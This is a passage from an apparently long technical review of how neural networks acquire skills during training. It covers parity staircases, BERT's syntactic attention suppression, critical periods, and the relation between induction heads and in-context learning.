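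The dependence comes from the learning method as much as from the task. Methods that fit a weighted sum of fixed features need on the order of $d^4$ examples for both targets, or 100 million if $d$ is 100, so the short terms don't help them. Abbe and colleagues also cite an algorithm by Chen and Meka that needs only about $d$ examples, whatever the leap, for a related problem with bell-curve (Gaussian) inputs.

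### What the theorems assume

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proves that for inputs of +1 and −1, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to learn the staircase, but no target with a leap above 1 can be learned from that many. The error on such a target stays above a fixed level whatever the learning rates. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer of many units and a smooth activation function, trained on fresh examples at every step. It assumes that the inputs are independent and that the target depends on a small set of them that stays fixed as $d$ grows.

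The figure of $d^3$ steps for the lone term is a conjecture for inputs of +1 and −1. The 2023 paper proves the corresponding rate for Gaussian inputs, but only for a modified form of training in which the network learns one layer at a time and a correction at each step stops the weights from growing too large. The researchers have proved that the dependence exists for binary inputs, but the figure of a million steps rests on the Gaussian proof, the calculation above and simulations.

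Some targets with a leap of 1 are still slow to learn. In $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2x_3$, the three variables have identical roles, so their weights grow together and the network needs many more steps to tell them apart. Almost any change to the coefficients of the four terms removes the problem.

Simulations agree with the theory under more ordinary conditions. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on this four-term staircase with $d = 100$, and the network learned the terms from shortest to longest. The 2023 paper includes a target whose terms contain 1, 5, 9 and 14 numbers. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found a new group of numbers.

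### Building a sixteen-bit parity from four-bit ones

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether developers can train a network on one narrow skill without teaching it anything else. Their inputs had 64 random bits and four control bits, and each control bit stood for a different set of four random bits. When one control bit was on, the network had to give the parity of its four bits, which the researchers call an atomic task. When all four were on, it had to give the parity of all 16 bits, which they call the composite task.

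Of 40 networks trained on equal amounts of all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, usually within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on that task alone learned it within 2 billion examples, even though they had five times as much practice at it, since a fifth of the mixed data was composite.

The obvious explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to learn a 16-bit parity directly. In line with this, networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than networks with one. They also succeeded somewhat more often, in 27 of 40 cases, compared with 19 of 40 for networks with one layer and 16 of 40 when that layer was widened to match the two-layer networks' total number of weights.

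But even the networks with one hidden layer, which had no second layer to combine the small parities, did better than those trained on the composite task alone. Michaud and colleagues conclude that some of the benefit must have another source. The staircase suggests that the atomic tasks also help a network find which 16 of the 64 bits matter.

Thirteen of the networks trained on the mixed data still failed, so training on the atomic tasks does not guarantee that a network will learn the composite task. A useful further control would replace the atomic tasks with four parities of unrelated bits, to test whether the benefit comes merely from having easier tasks in the data.

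Even in networks this small, a skill is much harder to remove cleanly from the weights than from the data. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated composite tasks, each with its own parts, then deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one composite task recoverable. They could often recover some of the other task too, because many neurons were used for both.

A network's loss can pause when it has learned only part of what a task requires. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), a task's answer is 0 if two hidden parities are both 1, and 1 otherwise. After the network learned the first parity, one task's loss paused at half a bit. This is the expected level because the first parity is 0 half the time, which settles the answer, and the other half of the time the answer is a coin flip without the second parity. The loss fell again when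 the network learned the second parity, which other tasks shared. The task requires both parities, just as long multiplication requires addition, so the pause doesn't show that knowing one parity made the other easier to learn.

### Learned by frequency or built on each other

Two general theories disagree about how common such dependence is. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and networks learn the most useful first. If the $k$-th most common quantum helps with a fraction $p_k$ of predictions, the theory assumes

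$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

with learning time proportional to $1/p_k$. When $\alpha$ is 0.4, the tenth quantum takes about 25 times as long to learn as the first. The team built a task with 500 separate three-bit parities whose frequencies followed this rule. Networks learned each parity suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta, or skills, in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. On a logarithmic plot, the sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the match is rough. The slope also reflects only how often the model uses each skill, and skills that depend on each other could produce the same distribution of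 frequencies. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy of dependent quanta might be more realistic than independent ones.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) builds that hierarchy into its theory. In this theory, a model first learns concepts from texts. A text that involves three concepts can teach the third only after the model knows the other two. Skills come in levels, and a model acquires a higher skill once it has all the required skills from the level below and at least one concept connected with the new skill.

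Small gaps in basic skills can lead to large gaps in higher-level ones. Suppose a model has 90% of the basic skills, every higher skill needs three from the level below, and the gaps are independent. The model could then acquire at most 73% of second-level skills, 39% of third-level skills and 6% of fourth-level skills. Nayak and Varshney use their framework to explain why abilities might appear suddenly in larger models and why progress might pause. However, they assume that higher skills require lower ones and did not show this in a trained model.

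The order in which skills appear cannot show whether later skills depend on basic ones, since basic skills may also be more common in the training data. A better test is to remove the data for a basic skill while keeping the amount of data for a later skill the same. The later skill should be delayed or never appear if it depends on the basic skill, and should appear at the usual time if the two are independent.

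A third possibility is that removing the earlier task makes the later capability appear sooner. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network learning two unrelated parities, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer one started to improve quickly only after the network had finished learning the common one. Both tasks change the same weights, and the common task at first has much more influence on each update, which slowed learning of the rarer one. Removing the common task's data should therefore let the network learn the rarer task sooner.

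An experiment in the same paper separates dependence from difficulty. A network with 32 input bits learned the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. It began to learn the four-bit parity as soon as it had mastered the two-bit ones. To test whether the four-bit parity came last only because it was harder, the researchers replaced it with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which was equally hard and equally frequent but did not contain either two-bit parity. The network learned this task much later, as a theory in which skills build on each other predicts. The delay cannot be explained if the network learns each task independently, according to its frequency.

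Changing the frequencies would be another test. The paper combines competition and dependence in one equation:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{B_i\,p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

Here $u_i$ is how much of skill $i$ the network has yet to learn, $p_i$ is how common the skill is, $\eta$ sets the overall speed and $N_0$ represents wasted effort. The sum in the denominator makes skills compete. The factor $B_i$ is 1 for a skill with no prerequisites, and is meant to stay low for any other skill until the network has learned its prerequisites. In a simulated chain of three skills, the network learned the first skill first even though it was the rarest and the last skill was the most common. The quantization model predicts the reverse order.

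Both theories could be right about different skills. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* suggests that when some skills appear much more often than others, networks learn them in separate stages with little interaction between them. A language model might learn thousands of facts this way but learn grammar or arithmetic by building on earlier skills.

### From parities to language models

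The closest evidence from a transformer comes from addition. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) replaced the thousands digit of each answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models then failed to learn the lower digits or learned them much later. Most error rates on those digits stayed near 90%, the level of random guessing, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. This dependence runs opposite to the method taught in school, where children start with the ones and carry to the left. The intervention is less exact than deleting a parity term because it adds noise to the training data as well as removing a skill.

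The methods carry over to language models more easily than the numerical results do. Experimenters can remove several simple skills at once. As a control, they can use an equally hard skill that doesn't need the supposed prerequisite, although such a skill is much harder to construct from text than from random bits.

The step counts apply to ordinary text only by analogy. Ordinary text has no equivalent of $d$ independent inputs, and nobody can write down the terms of a skill such as translation and count the leaps between them.

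Parity is also an extreme case because partial learning doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found three of the four numbers in the lone term still does no better than chance. A language model that has learned a third of the French words in a sentence can predict some of the translation, so training can improve translation directly from the start. Dependence between language skills is probably weaker than in these puzzles, and an earlier skill is more likely to help a later one develop than to be strictly required for it.

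## Blocking syntactic attention while a model learns grammar

Researchers have also blocked a mechanism while a model was learning a real language skill. Chen and colleagues, whose grammar study gave the earlier example of a prerequisite, discouraged one pattern of attention during training and measured the effect on grammar. This early result, from 2023, comes from small models with BERT's 12-layer design. During training, a program hides 15% of the tokens in a passage, and BERT fills them in from the words on both sides instead of predicting the next token.

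### Attention that follows sentence structure

Linguists can draw a sentence as a tree in which almost every word depends on another word, called its parent. In "The old dog chased cats", the parent of "old" is "dog", and the parent of both "dog" and "cats" is "chased". Some attention heads in a trained BERT model each specialise in one kind of relation between a word and its parent. One head may link adjectives to their nouns, while another links verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

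The parse score measures how well the attention heads identify each word's parent. A head's predicted parent for a word is the word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction. The researchers chose the most accurate head for each type of relation, then calculated the share of all words for which the chosen heads picked the right parent. They used newspaper articles that linguists had annotated.

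The researchers measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark that tests the model's behaviour, unlike the parse score, which describes a mechanism. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The researchers hide each word of a sentence in turn and add up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words. The model is correct if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total, so guessing would score 50%.

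### Two jumps during one drop in loss

In ordinary training, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The parse score rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy jumped soon afterwards. All three seeds followed this order.

Chen and colleagues dated each jump by the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply, instead of using a fixed threshold:

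$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \bigl[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\bigr] - \bigl[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\bigr]$$

Here $f(t)$ is the score at step $t$, and $\Delta$ is a chosen number of steps. If the scores at three evenly spaced checkpoints are 10, 12 and 30, the bend at the middle one is 18 − 2 = 16. Both jumps remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

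Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found the same order in three Pythia models. The parse score jumped at around 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply right after. The structure is therefore a precursor to learning harder grammar in both kinds of model.

### Penalising the structure

To find out whether grammar depends on the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

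$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden words, and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words whose parent is $x_i$. For each pair of parent and child, $\gamma$ is the strongest attention any head gives from one word to the other, plus the strongest in the opposite direction. Attention between related words raises the loss when $\lambda$ is positive, so training suppresses it, and lowers the loss when $\lambda$ is negative, so training promotes it.

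Suppose the strongest attention between "old" and "dog" is 0.6 in one direction and 0.3 in the other. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the value used for suppression, this pair adds 0.0009 to the loss, and a passage contains hundreds of such pairs. Because $\gamma$ depends on the strongest head in the whole network, the model can't avoid the penalty by moving this attention to another head, since the penalty would apply to that head as soon as it became the strongest.

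These are the averages over three seeds, after 100,000 steps (about 13 billion tokens) and 300,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model:

| Training | Loss, 100,000 / 300,000 steps | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 / 1.55 | 74% / 75% | 74% / 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 / 1.76 | 67% / 62% | 69% / 73% |
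| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 / 2.17 | 74% / 77% | 59% / 63% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 / 1.55 | 75% / 76% | 74% / 75% |

Models whose syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training never showed a clear jump in grammar scores. They still scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned some grammar without it. At 300,000 steps, the gap between them and ordinarily trained models was 13 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

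Promoting the structure lowered the loss early in training, but the models later fell far behind on everything except grammar. They had an even higher loss than the suppressed models but kept their normal BLiMP scores, which helps to rule out the possibility that the suppression penalty harmed grammar just by making the model worse overall.

### A rival strategy

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the loss began to fall rapidly at about 6,000 steps, long before the usual drop. The model seemed to have found another way to predict hidden words.

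To identify it, Chen and colleagues hid one token in text segments of different lengths. The suppressed models improved first on the longest segments and later on shorter ones. Their attention also depended less on how close a word was to the hidden one. The researchers infer that these models relied on the meaning of distant words. Similarly, a person might guess "goal" because the rest of the passage is about football, without working out the grammar of the sentence. The evidence is indirect, since a word that gets a lot of attention isn't necessarily important to the prediction.

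The two strategies probably compete in at least two ways. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head that gives 0.8 to a word's grammatical neighbours has only 0.2 left for the rest of the passage. Whichever strategy develops first also removes some of the loss that would have trained the model to develop the other. Syntactic attention can therefore be necessary for harder grammar and still compete with long-range prediction. Promoting it kept grammar intact but harmed the model's other abilities, as we would expect if the two strategies compete.

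Delaying syntactic attention might help if it crowds out something useful. When the researchers suppressed it for only the first 3,000 steps, it then formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary runs. Loss was slightly lower at 100,000 steps, but this advantage had disappeared by 300,000. Even the early advantage may be partly luck, because the researchers picked 3,000 steps for having the lowest loss of the durations they tried.

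Longer suppression was harmful. Models did worst when the researchers removed the penalty at around 6,000 steps, in the middle of the switch to the rival strategy. With still longer suppression, the later jump in parse score shrank and eventually vanished. The pattern was similar when every model had 50,000 steps to recover.

### Does grammar need the structure itself?

The penalty could harm grammar even if specialised heads were unnecessary. To choose "themselves" over "himself", a model has to use the fact that "patients" is plural. In a transformer, only attention carries information from one word's position to another's, and the penalty discourages attention directly between grammatically related words. It would therefore hinder any mechanism that relies on that attention, whether or not it uses specialised heads. The experiment is good evidence that harder grammar depends on attention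 between related words, but weaker evidence that it needs a separate head for each relation.

Chen and colleagues reply that they made the penalty as targeted as they could, but accept that the true cause may be a pattern closely associated with the structure. They add that the jump in grammar always came after the jump in structure, even when they changed the timing of the jump in structure. But removing the penalty frees every mechanism that relies on the same attention connections, so this doesn't show which mechanism grammar depended on. A useful control would penalise attention between unrelated words at similar distances. If that did not harm grammar, a general restriction on attention could not explain the result.

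Differences between seeds seem to be evidence against the structure's importance for grammar. Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their seed, the final parse score did not correlate significantly with the BLiMP score. Chen and colleagues describe a complete lack of correlation, but the R² they report, −317, is hard to interpret because an ordinary fitted line can't have a negative R² on its own data.

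One explanation is that grammar needs only a certain amount of the structure. In the promoted models, grammar performance jumped before the parse score had finished rising, so Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold. If all 25 models had passed it, the remaining differences in structure would not affect grammar. The comparison used final scores, so it can't show whether models that formed the structure early also learned grammar early. Only five of the 25 had public checkpoints from earlier in training, and these were too far apart to time the jumps.

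Aoyama and Wilcox tested two strengths of a similar penalty on small two-layer models that predict the next token. After the structure would normally have formed, BLiMP scores were highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger one. This is evidence that the penalty lowered the scores, though a stronger penalty also has stronger side effects. Grammar scores began rising at about 4 million tokens, and the structure formed between 16 and 64 million, so the earliest gains didn't depend on it. The study was mainly about predicting how long people take to read each word, and the penalised models were generally better at this.

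A trained model may no longer need such heads. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads that link verbs to their subjects in the smallest GPT-2 model. In "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "bed" and checked whether the model still preferred "blooming" to "made". The average score over their sentences fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, where 1 means the model treats the true subject as the subject and 0 means it treats the other noun as the subject.

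By this measure, random sets of four other heads had a larger effect than the subject heads in 12% of simulated comparisons, so the difference was not statistically significant. A second measure, based on every possible next word, did support a special role for the subject heads, with random sets having a larger effect in 3.5% of comparisons. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the same information may be available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads may be left over from an earlier stage of training when they mattered more. They couldn't test the second idea because GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints.

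Researchers could let BERT develop both syntactic attention and grammatical ability before applying the penalty. If BERT kept its grammatical ability after losing syntactic attention, then syntactic attention would resemble the brain pathway that rats needed to learn a lever task but not to perform it. If BERT lost that ability too, then syntactic attention would be part of how it uses grammar, and might or might not also help it learn grammar.

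### Critical periods

The failure to recover from long suppression resembles a critical period, a stretch of development when a change has effects that later experience can't undo. For example, a cataract in infancy can leave a person with poor vision even after surgery, while one that develops later in life may do little lasting harm.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a cataract in an image classifier by blurring all its training images at first, then training it on sharp images for another 160 epochs (passes through the data). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. A 40-epoch blur did the most damage when it began at around epoch 30, and had little or no effect when it began much later.

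Turning the images upside down caused no lasting harm, and replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail doesn't exist, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images. The damage from blurring came partly from what the network learned from the blurred images, much as BERT's rival strategy may have hindered its syntactic attention structure. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds such periods even in much simpler networks and links the learning of features to competition between sources of information.

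Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they found a critical period. In the main text, they say that a critical period ends when the rival strategy takes over. In an appendix, they say there is none, because models learn the structure as soon as the penalty is gone. The appendix is right about brief suppression but not about long suppression. Their scores at 300,000 steps include models freed from the penalty after 3,000 steps but none freed later, so it isn't clear whether the damage from longer suppression is permanent.

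A mechanism might fail to form late in training because the data no longer creates enough pressure to learn it, or because no attention heads are free to perform it. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) tests these explanations in a small model that had trained on other data for so long that it no longer formed a certain two-layer circuit. Doubling the pressure to learn the circuit failed in all three attempts. Adding a pair of new heads, one in each layer, worked about 15% of the time, and the circuit then formed within 200 to 500 steps. Adding new heads to only one layer failed in all six attempts. The same test on BERT could show whether the rival strategy had occupied the heads that syntactic attention needed.

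Late learning is not always harder, however. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on German or Finnish and then on English. They learned English at least as well as models trained on both languages from the start. A critical period appeared only when the researchers penalised changes to weights that mattered for the first language. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) reports no clear critical period in speech models either. Models that started a second language later tended to be better at telling its sounds apart.

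*Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that early exposure to a language changed speech models' internal representations, and the changes lasted long after the exposure ended, even when no measurable skill remained. Testing only skills could therefore miss an effect of early training on later learning.

*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) froze individual layers of transformers that learn an artificial task in stages. Freezing any one of several layers early often greatly delayed the second stage or prevented it within 1,000 epochs. Some layers had to stay trainable for several epochs after the model had learned the first stage. The second stage therefore needed further changes in those layers, but this doesn't show that learning the first stage made those changes easier.

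Timing can also matter without a critical period. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares adding artificial, non-linguistic training data at different points. On average, this data improved later question answering most when it came before language training, helped less during it, and did not help afterwards. However, when the data comes later, the model also has less language training left in which to build on it.

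The best time to intervene can also depend on the goal. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started the same safety measures, such as removing or rephrasing harmful text, after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% often produced the most robust models. Starting at the beginning worked better when the researchers steered the model towards safe answers as it wrote.

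### Intervening before and after a shortcut forms

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, applied the same penalty before, during and after an unwanted behaviour appeared. The 8-billion-parameter model learned through reinforcement learning to answer questions about videos. To measure how much it ignored the order of events, Xu shuffled the video frames and counted how often the answer stayed the same. This shortcut score was already 0.75 to 0.78 early in training, then rose to about 0.91, mostly between steps 16 and 24, in both seeds tested.

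Xu resumed training with the penalty for 50 more steps from checkpoints before, during and after this rise. The score fell to 0.60 in the run that started before the rise and to between 0.74 and 0.78 in the one that started during it. It stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 in the run that started afterwards. The penalty worked better when it was applied early, at least over 50 steps, but Xu did only one run from each starting point.

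Another run, of 150 steps, used the same penalty from the start, but the score still rose to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. Applying the penalty early therefore didn't reliably prevent the shortcut, and the shortcut was reversible once it had formed.

The penalty also meant that a wrong answer could score higher than a correct one. A correct answer earned 0.9 points, and correct formatting earned 0.1. The penalty subtracted 1 point if an answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling, leaving a total of zero, while a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. With this penalty, accuracy on the test questions fell from 82% to 61%. Xu argues that the shortcut had inflated the original accuracy, but the incentive to answer incorrectly could also have contributed.

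We would need longer runs to tell whether the late penalty missed a critical period or just worked more slowly. If the score stayed high after several hundred more steps, the shortcut would have become hard to undo. If it eventually fell as far as it did with the early penalty, starting late would only have delayed the drop.

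## Whether copying circuits are needed for learning from examples

BERT's ability to handle harder grammar seems to depend on an attention pattern that forms earlier in training. Learning from examples once seemed to depend on copying in a similar way, because models appeared to acquire both abilities in the same short stretch of training. Since 2022, researchers have tested this link by changing the architecture, supplying parts of the copying circuit during training, and disabling attention heads in trained models. In the most direct test, they trained models in a setting where copying was of little use, and the models still learned many tasks from examples.

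### How the circuit copies a token

Suppose a prompt reads "fox 7 owl 2 fox" and the model should continue with "7". At each position, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier ones, and brings over the values from the positions that match best. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divide copying into five steps, which use one head in each of two layers:

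1. At "7", the first head attends to the token just before it, "fox".
2. The head adds a record of "fox" to the information stored at "7". In the same way, it adds a record of "owl" at "2".
3. At the second "fox", the later head takes its query from the current token, its keys from the records that the first head added, and its values from the tokens themselves.
4. The query matches the key at "7", so the later head attends there.
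5. The later head copies "7" to the output, which makes "7" more probable as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't copy this way because it has no earlier head to record which token came before "7".

### Two abrupt changes at once

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th, which later researchers call the token-loss difference. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. At 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. In one-layer models, no induction heads formed and the difference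 stayed small.

The team compared the models' predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the jump. The models got better at finishing "the Dursleys", a name that appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley". We would expect both changes from models that had just learned to copy.

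As mentioned earlier, other mechanisms might have formed at the same time, for example if the models had just learned to use the output of one layer in the next. To test the link to induction heads, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the key at each position $j$ could include part of the previous token's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own value of $s$, between 0 and 1. The key at "7" can now contain information about "fox" without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models improved at using context too, and deeper models improved sooner. One-layer models have no second layer, so learning to combine layers can't explain their improvement. However, the new keys help with anything that depends on the preceding token, not only exact copying.

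The team also disabled heads at test time. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. The team had no such results for its largest models and described the evidence there as mainly correlational.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" for both few-shot learning (doing a task from a few examples in the prompt) and the broader ability that the token-loss difference measures. Olsson and colleagues chose the broader meaning because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher tests.

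Copying contributes directly to this broader ability. A model that can complete "Dursleys" the fifth time the name appears will have a lower loss late in the text, even if it can't learn a task from examples. Few-shot learning often requires an answer that the model can't copy from the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it has to work out that the task is to name capitals and then supply "Cairo".

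The jump in the token-loss difference seems to come mostly from copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, recalculated the difference using only texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On this measure, an ordinary model improved gradually, with no jump. Induction heads are therefore partly a component of the ability that Olsson and colleagues measured, much as addition is a component of long multiplication. Whether they help a model learn few-shot tasks is a separate question.

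### What has to form before copying works

Singh and colleagues investigated why copying appears so suddenly. They trained small transformers with two attention layers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with their labels, then a third character from one of the same two classes, which the model had to label. They reassigned the labels in every prompt, so memorising them didn't help. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time, because the models had learned only to pick one of the two labels in the prompt, and then jumped to 99.99%.

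Using a method they call clamping, the researchers fixed part of the network's internal activity throughout training to what a working circuit would produce, and watched how quickly the rest of the network learned. Supplying perfect attention to the previous token made little difference to the jump. Supplying everything the first layer contributes shortened the jump from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. When the researchers supplied the whole matching process and left only the copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start.

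Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to develop together: recording the previous token, matching the current token to those records, and copying the result. They illustrate this with a simplified model, which in its simplest form has one number for each part and the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Training pushes $a$ up with a strength of $bc(1 - abc)$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, the push is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1 and $a$ is still 0.1, the push is 0.9, about 90 times as strong. The lone parity term described earlier is hard to learn for the same reason.

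These experiments intervened during training, so they are good evidence that having some parts of the circuit helps a network learn the rest. But all those parts belong to one skill, so the experiments do not show whether copying helps a model learn anything else.

The circuit is also redundant. Each network had eight heads in its second layer. In the finished network, the strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together without it. The researchers then retrained the network from the same initial weights with only one of the eight heads active. Each head could learn the task, so no particular head was a prerequisite, but the jump came later than in the full network.

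### A rival that first helps and then blocks

A strategy that helps a model learn to use its prompt can also eventually replace that ability. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave each of 12,800 classes of characters a permanent label. Each prompt again contained two labelled characters and a third from one of the same classes. The model could read the answer from the prompt or memorise each class's label.

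The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to find out which strategy a model was using. A model that uses the prompt's labels outputs the swapped label, while one that uses memorised labels outputs the original. Models first learned to use the prompt's labels, then gradually switched to memorised ones. Their final strategy still depended partly on the prompt, because they could output a memorised label only if it appeared there.

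Both strategies used the second layer, whose heads copied a label to the output throughout. The strategy switched because heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead.

Because of this overlap, the researchers could test whether one strategy helps a network learn the other. They first trained a network on prompts with constantly changing labels, so it could succeed only by reading the prompt. It made very slow progress. They then gave a new network the second layer from a model that had finished switching to memory, and kept that layer fixed. The new network quickly learned to read the prompt.

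The donor model had once read labels from the prompt, which might have left something useful in its second layer. The researchers therefore repeated the test with donors trained only on prompts that required memorised labels. The second layer helped if the donor had trained on between about 10 million and 32 million prompts, but not if it had trained on fewer or more. They also took late checkpoints from the memorising run and continued training them on data that allowed either strategy. These models never learned to read labels from the prompt.

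The memory strategy therefore helped learning from examples while it was partly developed and competed with it once complete. If the researchers had transferred the second layer at only one stage, they might have found only one of these effects. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term borrowed from game theory.

They also found that the small models kept reading the prompt instead of switching to memory when the matching character in the prompt was exactly the same image as the one to be labelled. A 12-layer model trained on similar data also showed no sign of switching.

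### From copying heads to function-vector heads

Function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples show, may matter more for few-shot learning than induction heads. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes how inserting the function vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms even when its prompt contains no antonym examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. A head got a high score if this made the model favour the correct answer.

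Few heads were both top induction heads and top function-vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of each kind had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. The top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads, and vice versa.

This correlation can make ordinary test-time experiments misleading. Disabling the strongest induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy, but some of those heads may also have carried information about the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test with the top 2% of function-vector heads left intact. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads then did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy.

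The difference grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model both kinds of head had similar effects. The choice of measure also mattered. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than function-vector heads did. Much of the conflict with earlier research therefore comes from using one term for two abilities.

The importance of induction heads may also depend on the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with two others of the same effective depth. One started with few layers, some of which were repeatedly duplicated during training, and the other ran the same block of layers several times. Disabling the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot performance more in these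 two models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads remained important in all three.

### Two explanations for heads that change

Induction heads in the Pythia models emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training and found that many of the strongest function-vector heads had started as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

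The one-way change suggests that copying prepares a head for its later function, but the timing alone makes a change in the other direction unlikely. No function-vector heads existed at step 1,000, and by the time they appeared, the average score of the top induction heads was level or falling.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction heads are an early form of function-vector heads. On this view, learning to copy helps a head develop a more useful mechanism, which then replaces copying. This would explain why induction heads turn into function-vector heads but not the reverse, and why disabling pure induction heads does little harm to a finished model. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so a head doesn't have to start by copying.

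The second conjecture is that function-vector heads combine copying with another mechanism. They would still copy, but their induction scores would fall because their attention is divided among several functions. This would explain why the two scores are correlated. However, if copying were essential, disabling function-vector heads that don't copy should have had less effect, but it greatly reduced few-shot accuracy.

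Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, which gives the stepping-stone idea some support. Copying could have caused these first gains, or both could have come from something else the models learned at that stage. Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

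### Training a model with little reason to copy

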